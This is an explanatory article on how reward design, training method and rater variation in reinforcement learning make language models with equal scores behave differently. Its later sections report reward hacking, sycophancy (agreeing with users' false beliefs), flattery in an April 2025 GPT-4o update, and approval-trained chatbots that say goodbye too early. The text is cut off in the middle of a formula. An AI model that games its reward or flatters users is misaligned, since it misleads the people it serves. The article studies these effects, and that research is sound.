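# Why Language Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning Behave Differently at the Same Overall Score: Reward Design, Training Method and Rater Variation

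## How language models are trained on reward and given an overall score

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant partly by training it on rewards, which are numbers for how good its answers are. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training software makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. Developers and outside testers then tend to sum up the model in one figure, such as the share of test questions it gets right or its score on a public leaderboard, but two models with the same figure can behave quite differently.

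In an example from *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude and a Mistral model all correctly expanded the acronym HTTP when asked about it. GPT-5.5 used very few words. The Claude and Mistral answers were livelier, with more bold type and emojis, and Claude's was the longest. A test that marks only the expansion would give all of them full marks.

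Behavioural traits are measurable tendencies in a model's answers, such as length, emphasis, liveliness, hedging or refusing. Findeis and colleagues prefer the term "personality trait", which they use only for characteristics that distinguish one model's answers from others' and that people do not usually consider a capability. A model's behavioural profile is its levels on many traits over a stated set of prompts. The definition includes the prompts because the same model may give short answers about acronyms and long ones about headaches.

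### From predicting text to earning reward

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

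Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The learning rule stays the same, but the model now trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns to imitate the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of this step and the ones after it. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote the example answers for about 13,000 fine-tuning prompts.

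Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one, so the third step collects preferences. Raters (people who judge model answers) see several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, though they don't always agree. For InstructGPT, raters did this on about 33,000 prompts.

The fourth step turns those choices into a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. Developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links pairwise choices to one score per item:

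P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j, rᵢ and rⱼ are the two answers' scores, and e is the base of the natural logarithm, about 2.718. The difference rᵢ − rⱼ is the log-odds that the rater prefers answer i. For example, if answer i scores 2 and answer j scores 1, the rater should prefer answer i with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference between scores matters.

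For each pair, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice, so less probable choices produce a larger loss. In the illustrative case, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the more probable answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the other one. The software adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss.

Reinforcement learning is the fifth step. The language model being trained is now called the policy, which is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. It generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. This step needs no human labels, and InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for it. Supervised fine-tuning corrects a model token by token against a given text, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives the whole answer a single score. The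 tone, length and layout that happen to accompany a high score can therefore all become more likely.

Few current models go through the five steps just once. Lambert describes the Tülu 3 recipe as instruction tuning on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on around 10,000 prompts whose answers can be checked automatically. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularised open reasoning training, alternated fine-tuning with two separate rounds of reinforcement learning. Some 2026 recipes first train several specialist models and then train one final model to match them all. Kimi K3 used nine specialists. A difference in behaviour between two finished models could therefore have arisen in any of perhaps a dozen training stages.

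### What the training aims at

If reward were all that counted, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well. A reward model is only accurate on answers resembling those it learned from, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, and a policy without any restraint may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from the starting model. Training seeks the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

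E r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol x stands for a prompt, y for an answer, and r(x, y) for the reward given to that answer. E means the average over prompts from the training set and over answers that the policy generates. π₀ is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to answer y on prompt x. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they diverge. The number β (beta) sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀ and leaves it less room to increase reward. The whole second term is called the KL penalty.

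This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The policy π′ gives each answer a probability equal to its starting probability times exp(reward / β), divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers to the prompt, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives the negative of the divergence between π and π′, plus log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π′.

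Suppose the starting model gives a short answer about HTTP with probability 0.6 and a long one with probability 0.4, and the reward is 1 for the short answer and 2 for the long one. With β = 1, the products are 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63 and 0.4 × e² = 2.96. After renormalising, the short answer falls to 36 per cent and the long one rises to 64 per cent. The objective is then 1.52, compared with 1.40 if the model is left unchanged. Always giving the long answer would score only 1.08, because the penalty for moving so far from the starting model outweighs the extra reward. The same reward and starting model produce different behaviour at other settings of β, with the long answer reaching only 45 per cent at β = 5 but 83 per cent at β = 0.5.

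The formula gives the target of training, but real training may not reach it. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to enumerate, so reinforcement learning works from samples and stops when the developers decide it has gone far enough. Many recent runs that train models to reason also drop the KL penalty, so the formula no longer gives the target for those models. Lambert attributes dropping the penalty to longer runs and to rewards that are harder to exploit, and names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the examples.

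### The main methods

Most reinforcement learning for language models works by sampling an answer and comparing its reward with a baseline, which is roughly the reward one would have expected. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the reward is above the baseline and lowers it if the reward is below.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. PPO computes the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. It clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive for a very large change in a single update. With language models, PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses this prediction as its baseline.

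Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value model. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, it samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, which the standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The advantage is then about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

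Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on differences in reward, leaving a loss that one can minimise directly on the policy. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, since in its basic form the policy generates nothing during training. People routinely compare it with PPO because both optimise the same objective.

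In best-of-n selection, the model generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the top-scoring one. The model's weights don't change. If developers then fine-tune the model on the top-scoring answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling.

The discussion so far assumes a learned reward model, but any number that rates an answer during training can serve as the reward. A verifiable reward comes from checking the answer automatically. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 puts its final answer in a marked box, and a short program gives a reward of 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of software tests, sometimes with partial credit. PPO and GRPO work with either kind of reward, so the source of the reward and the training method are separate choices. If an experiment changes both at once,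 researchers cannot separate their effects.

### Overall scores and matched comparisons

An overall score is a single number used to rank models. The simplest is accuracy, the proportion of test questions answered correctly. It is averaged over all the questions and, when testers sample several answers to each, over those answers too. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent. Accuracy does not reflect how an answer is written, except when the wording or format causes the marking program to make an error. This effect can be large; according to Lambert, changing only the prompt's formatting can reduce a model's accuracy from 60 per cent to nearly zero.

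A win rate is the proportion of head-to-head comparisons in which raters, or an AI judge (a language model used in their place), prefer one model's answer to another's. It averages over prompts and judges, and it depends on both models being compared. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points. Adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt improved its answers and lowered InstructGPT's win rate to 71 per cent.

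Leaderboard scores extend head-to-head comparison to many models. Arena, a public site where users compare answers from anonymous models, puts the votes into the Bradley–Terry formula again, this time with whole models as the items, as its *FAQ* explains. It multiplies the resulting coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". A model's score averages over the prompts users chose to type, the models it was compared with, and the people who voted. Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst positions a model could hold given the statistical uncertainty, because neighbouring models' scores are often too close to separate.

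To learn how a training choice affects behaviour at a given score, we need to compare models that have equal overall scores and differ only in that choice. The models in the HTTP example tied on that one question, but they come from three companies and differ in pretraining data, size and nearly everything else. InstructGPT and GPT-3 share an architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data, but a win rate of 85 per cent is far from a tie. The DeepSeekMath models before and after reinforcement learning are more than five points apart on GSM8K, so any difference in their behaviour might just accompany the gain in skill.

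## Why an equal score does not fix behaviour

Many different behavioural profiles can produce the same overall score. Suppose a tester defines quality as 2 × accuracy + 1 × warmth, with both traits on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with accuracy 0.6 and warmth 0.8 scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. A model with accuracy 0.8 and warmth 0.4 also scores 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0, although it makes half as many mistakes and is half as warm. Any model whose warmth equals 2 − 2 × accuracy gets the same score, from one with accuracy 0.5 and warmth 1 to one with accuracy 1 and warmth 0. Traits missing from the formula, such as length or hedging, can vary freely without changing the score.

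Some benchmarks use such formulas. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that handle phone calls. It gives half of the score for completing the task and half for the quality of the conversation. The researchers keep the halves separate because "each can hide the other". A model that books the right delivery slot but confuses the caller could tie with one that explains everything clearly but books the wrong slot. A narrower score conceals even more. Six of the seven models in the study were within 6.4 points of each other at choosing the correct software tool, but their overall scores spanned 24.4 points.

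Averaging over prompts can also hide differences between models. For example, raters might compare models A and B on 100 prompts, half about programming and half about personal problems. They might prefer A on 40 of the 50 programming prompts and B on 40 of the 50 personal ones. Each model wins 50 comparisons, so their win rates and Bradley–Terry scores are equal, as they would be if each model had won half the comparisons on each topic. A tie can also hide groups of raters with opposite preferences.

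An average score also does not show how consistent a model is. Suppose one model answers half of the questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none, while another answers every question correctly under half of its wordings. Both average 50 per cent. If each question is asked in five random wordings, the consistent model gets all five right on 50 per cent of the questions and none right on the rest. The erratic model gets at least one right on 97 per cent of the questions, but all five right on only 3 per cent.

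In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared 118 pairs of real models whose average success across wordings of a task differed by at most 2 points. In 53 per cent of the pairs, one model did better when one success in five wordings was enough, and the other did better when all five had to succeed. Many of these reversals were small, and the gaps on both measures exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. Some reversal also follows from arithmetic. With two wordings instead of five, the rate of succeeding on at least one and the rate of succeeding on both always add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, the one that leads on one rate must trail on the other.

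The largest reversal was between Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their averages were within 0.1 points, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead when all five answers had to be right and 9.3 points behind when only one had to be. But the two releases differ in more than one training choice, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them.

### Underspecification

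D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that, in practice, training often produces models that score equally but behave differently. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other inputs, but their scores on that test data give no reason to choose one over another.

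Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty) and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only that rate. For illustration, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic the first has about 30 per cent of the population infected at once and the second has under 5 per cent. Which version a fitting program returns depends on arbitrary details such as its starting guess.

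Neural networks have far more unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, such as the network's initial weights. The classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but their accuracy varied much more on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

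They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. To measure how far each version relied on gender stereotypes about jobs, they correlated its gender associations with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. These are very close to matched comparisons, since the scores are nearly equal and only the seeds differ, but none of the models were trained by reinforcement learning.

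### Reward models with nearly equal accuracy

Reward models learn from a fixed set of preferences, so the same problem can affect the training signal itself. In the classic experiment, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. At the largest size, average accuracy on held-out preferences was 71.4 per cent for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2 per cent for helpful dialogue, with standard deviations across the 25 models of only 0.8 and 0.6 points.

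The reward models were much less alike when the researchers used them for best-of-16 selection. Two reward models from different pretraining seeds selected different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three sizes. This is possible at an accuracy of around 70 per cent, because two reward models that each misjudge 30 per cent of pairs may make the same mistakes or may disagree on as many as 60 per cent of pairs. Agreement is also harder when picking one answer out of 16, since several may be almost equally good, and users might not notice the difference.

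As PPO trained a model to write summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled its answers and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models came from different pretraining seeds. This makes sense, because the policy was moving away from the kind of answers in the preference data. Combining several reward models helped but did not solve the problem, because the models shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

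Later studies found large differences between newer reward models too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one copy of Google's Gemma 2B but have separate scoring layers. Their scores for the same answers differed by more than a constant offset. A constant offset would have been harmless because it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on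 Llama gave its highest to "freedom".

The team also had the reward models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a public voting site. The average rank correlation between two reward models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, so they put roughly 78 per cent of pairs in the same order. Their overall scores were not equal, ranging from 2nd to 31st place on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. In the single-token test, reward models with similar leaderboard positions tended to rank tokens similarly, and sharing a base model added only a little to this similarity. The leaderboard score was therefore quite informative about how a reward model would rank items, though much could not be predicted from the score alone.

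In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the base model by training reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The word probabilities of the two pretrained models already showed the same leanings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Making it small took roughly 100,000 pairs, which still did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen. A developer who chooses a base model is also choosing its size, architecture and pretraining data.

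### Why accuracy does not determine the trained policy

Even two reward models that agree on every ranking can produce different policies. A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, but training also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. In the earlier HTTP example, with β = 1, cutting the reward gap from 1 to 0.2 would lower the long answer's final probability from 64 to 45 per cent without changing the ranking.

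That calculation concerns the end point of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly training progresses. Its key quantity is reward variance, which is calculated over the answers the policy gives to a prompt and is the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the mean reward. It is low if the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same reward.

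For example, a policy might be equally likely to give answers a, b and c, listed here from worst to best. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks them perfectly, but its reward variance is only about 0.00007. Another scores them 0.2, 0 and 1. It puts a and b in the wrong order, but its variance is 0.19. Answer c's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean, is 0.01 with the accurate reward model and 0.6 with the inaccurate one. Since training raises an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the inaccurate reward model initially raises c's probability 60 times as fast.

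Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance keeps a small gradient from growing quickly during training, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the training objective small. They derived a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a given amount. This minimum is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

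Accuracy sets no lower limit on reward variance, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, the researchers also proved that training can be fast with an almost entirely inaccurate reward model if it gives one good answer a much higher reward than the rest. Because variance depends on which answers the policy tends to give, the best reward model for one policy may be poor for another.

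They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the reward model ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. Five learned reward models correctly ranked 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own answers and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking exactly but squeezed the rewards closer together, which reduced the variance to 0.11. Training with this perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several starting policies, the most effective reward model depended on the starting policy.

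The runs in the Pythia experiment differed only in the reward, but the resulting policies did not score equally, so the experiment is mainly evidence about how quickly each reward changes the policy. Speed affects behaviour because developers usually stop training after a few passes, when a slow reward has changed the policy less. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, since a policy trained on an inaccurate reward can start to exploit the reward's errors and get worse by the true measure. In best-of-n selection, only the reward model's ranking of responses matters, and a perfectly accurate model is always optimal. The proofs don't cover GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would enlarge small gaps in reward, although the researchers report that their conclusions held in experiments with GRPO.

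### Which reward errors matter

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by their effect on training. In the paper's simplest setting, an answer's logit (its unnormalised log-probability) grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The logit of a common answer with a decent reward can therefore grow faster than that of a rare answer with an excellent reward.

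Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 29 per cent and bad ones 70 per cent, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.46. The excellent answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.46 = 0.015, and the mediocre answer's at 0.29 × 1.26 = 0.36, so the mediocre answer soon becomes by far the most likely. As the average reward approaches 0.8, the excellent answer has only a small advantage and a tiny probability, so training can stall for a very long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the error helps, because only the excellent answer is above average and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues saw both outcomes in a simulation with the same three reward values, and the delay was longer when the excellent answer was rarer at the start.

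A wrong reward is harmless if the policy almost never gives the answer, because that answer has little weight in training. An error is also usually harmless if it leaves the answer's reward below the policy's average, because the answer still tends to become less likely. The best-known harmful error is rewarding a bad answer more than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns more reward without giving better answers. But a moderate reward for a common bad answer can also do harm, because the policy may get stuck giving that answer.

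The theory assumes a single prompt, a simple policy and exact gradients, so the team also tested it on real language models. They trained each of four models with 13 reward models, and devised a version of accuracy that ignores wrong rankings likely to be benign. This version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is not enough on its own for choosing a reward model.

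In another experiment, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each contained two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Different behaviours can also earn the same average score under partial credit. A model that always follows the easy instruction and never the hard one averages 0.5, as does a model that follows both on half of the prompts and neither on the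 rest.

### What a broader set of tests rules out

Models with the same score can differ only in ways that leave the score unchanged. With the formula 2 × accuracy + warmth, a score of 2.0 allows any warmth from 0 to 1. If the tester also requires accuracy of at least 0.75, warmth can't exceed 0.5. If the tester reports accuracy and warmth separately, two models that match on both figures have the same average accuracy and warmth. A high score also limits how much models can differ. Two models that each get 99 per cent of questions right can differ in correctness on at most 2 per cent of them, though they may still differ in tone on all of them.

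D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stress tests, which use designed inputs to probe particular behaviours. In the epidemic example, medical data on how long patients stay infectious would determine D, and the growth rate would then determine β. Language models have many more behaviours to check, and it is easy to miss one. For example, OpenAI's tests before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o included none specifically for flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days. A new test also constrains behaviour much less if its result is averaged into the overall score, because better arithmetic can then offset more flattery.

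## How the mix of reward signals sets a model's habits

Averaging can hide flattery in a reward just as it can in a test score, because developers usually build the reward by adding several signals together. They want answers that are correct, helpful, safe, well written and popular with users, and each aim can have its own signal. The standard combination is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + … + wₙ · rₙ(x, y)

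Here r₁ might be a verifiable reward for correctness, r₂ a reward model's score for helpfulness, and r₃ the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each signal counts. A gain on one signal can make up for a loss on another, as with the earlier score for accuracy and warmth.

A reward signal's influence depends on its scale as well as its weight. A helpfulness score that varies over 10 points and is weighted 0.1 has the same influence as one that varies over 1 point and is weighted 1.

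### Which traits grow

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), also shows which traits training will strengthen. Let g(x, y) be the level of some trait in an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). 1/β is the optimisation pressure, which rises as the penalty weakens.

Taking logarithms gives log π′ = log π₀ + (1/β) · r − log Z. As 1/β rises, the term log Z grows at a rate equal to the policy's current average reward, E[r]. The logarithm of an answer's probability therefore changes at the rate r − E[r], and the probability itself changes at the rate π′ · (r − E[r]). Multiplying by g and adding up over all answers gives the change in the average level of the trait:

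dE[g] / d(1/β) = E[g · r] − E[g] · E[r] = Cov(g, r)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, although they use β for the pressure itself. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward under the current policy, whether or not anyone meant to reward the trait. Covariances add up, so each signal contributes its weight times its covariance with the trait.

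As an example with illustrative numbers, suppose a user asks about a flawed business plan, and the starting model is equally likely to give an agreeable answer or a candid one. The main signal has a weight of 1 and scores the candid answer 1.0 higher. User feedback has a weight of w and scores the agreeable answer 1.5 higher. The agreeable answer's total advantage is 1.5w − 1.0. With β = 0.5, dividing by β gives the log-odds of an agreeable answer, 3w − 2.

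| Feedback weight | Reward advantage of the agreeable answer | Log-odds | Agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 60% |
| 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 73% |

The model favours agreeable answers once the feedback weight exceeds two-thirds, although the scores each signal gives the two answers haven't changed. More optimisation pressure makes the model give the favoured answer even more often. At β = 0.1, it would give agreeable answers only 2 per cent of the time with a feedback weight of 0.4, and 88 per cent with a weight of 0.8.

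The covariance is p(1 − p) times the reward advantage, where p is the current share of agreeable answers. At a feedback weight of 1.0, the covariance starts at 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the share initially rises at 12.5 percentage points per unit of pressure. By the time the share reaches 73 per cent, the rate has slowed to 9.8 points.

The rule describes the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. It also treats every prompt separately, although one network has to answer them all.

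### Changing the weights on purpose

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, that reward weights can change a model's behaviour. They used PPO to train the language model T5-large to answer questions from supplied passages. Three reward models scored relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The researchers fixed the accuracy weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3, and set the relevance weight to 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2.

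The three policies scored similarly (49.0, 49.9 and 48.7) on Rouge, which measures word overlap with a human-written answer. But as the relevance weight fell from its highest to its lowest value, the answers became 46 per cent longer, the share of clauses that the relevance model accepted fell from 64 to 43 per cent, and the share of sentences that the factual model accepted rose from 76 to 86 per cent.

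None of the three signals measured length. According to the researchers, the relevance model penalised background material from the passages, so a lower weight on relevance let the policy include more of it. In terms of the rule, length had a negative covariance with the relevance signal. This is close to a matched comparison, since only one weight varied, the Rouge scores were within 1.2 points, and the results are averages over three runs. The relevance and accuracy figures come from the same reward models that trained the policies, but the researchers also read 30 examples and saw the expected pattern in 24.

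Larger changes did affect the overall score. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model altogether, the answers became 76 per cent longer, with much of the text copied from the passages. Rouge on the development questions fell from 44.3 to 38.5.

Weights were less dependable in later experiments. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, which should have allowed longer answers. With GRPO, these changes moved the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the length weight reached 0.25.

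According to Liu and colleagues, the model could learn to be brief much more easily than it could learn to be right, so it maximised the length reward almost regardless of the weight. The way GRPO normalises rewards may also contribute. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the length weight completely. The researchers' own method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then applies the weights. The same cuts in weight had little effect with GDPO too, so the cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

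Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct did help. With this change, lowering the reward's weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers. Two models trained with GDPO, differing only in whether they used the original or the conditional length reward, both reached 93.9 per cent accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. On AIME, however, the conditional reward raised accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent and the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

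The reward weights can also change during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), the automatically adjusted weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. The model learned to be concise early but still needed to improve its accuracy.

A model can even score lower on a quality when the reward gives that quality extra weight. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. Automatic checks scored the diagrams for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. In the Llama runs that began with supervised fine-tuning, each quality scored lower when it had extra weight than when all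 three were weighted equally. Extra weight on syntax reduced the syntax score from 0.93 to 0.66.

At the exact optimum, raising one signal's weight alone can't lower that signal's average, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative. Unstable training is a more likely explanation for the Llama results. On Llama without supervised fine-tuning, the study's two mathematically equivalent versions of the equal-weight reward produced syntax scores of 0.84 and 0.66. With noise that large, we can't attribute a similar drop to the weights.

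The fine-tuned Qwen models were steadier. The two equivalent rewards gave scores within 0.02 of each other on all three qualities. Emphasising readability raised the readability score from 0.92 to 0.95 and lowered the syntax score from 0.89 to 0.81. The average of the three scores fell only from 0.79 to 0.78, so this pair is also close to a matched comparison. But emphasising faithfulness slightly lowered the faithfulness score and raised the readability score.

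### User approval as a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested the effect of rewarding a model for user approval, using real users. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

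Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Users gave Love reactions 9.7 per cent more often when the Love reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28 per cent more often at 0.3, than when there was no Love reward. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. These models differ in one training choice but don't have equal scores, because the helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher one.

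The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while average length changed by no more than 2 per cent. The models also developed an unwanted habit of saying goodbye. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 and then 2.8 per cent, and at the highest weight the model sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Both Love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often reacted at the end of a pleasant conversation. Saying goodbye was therefore correlated with higher reward, even when the user had not finished.

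### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

A more serious side effect of rewarding approval is sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In their analysis, each prompt carries a stance, which the user may state outright or imply through the wording of a question. In the main version of the analysis, agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the stance and 0 if it doesn't. A policy's sycophancy is its average agreement over prompts with a false stance, so mistakes on neutral questions don't count.

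The first theorem in Shapira and colleagues gives the total change between the starting model and the best policy, again as a covariance. For a yes-or-no trait such as agreement, it simplifies to:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

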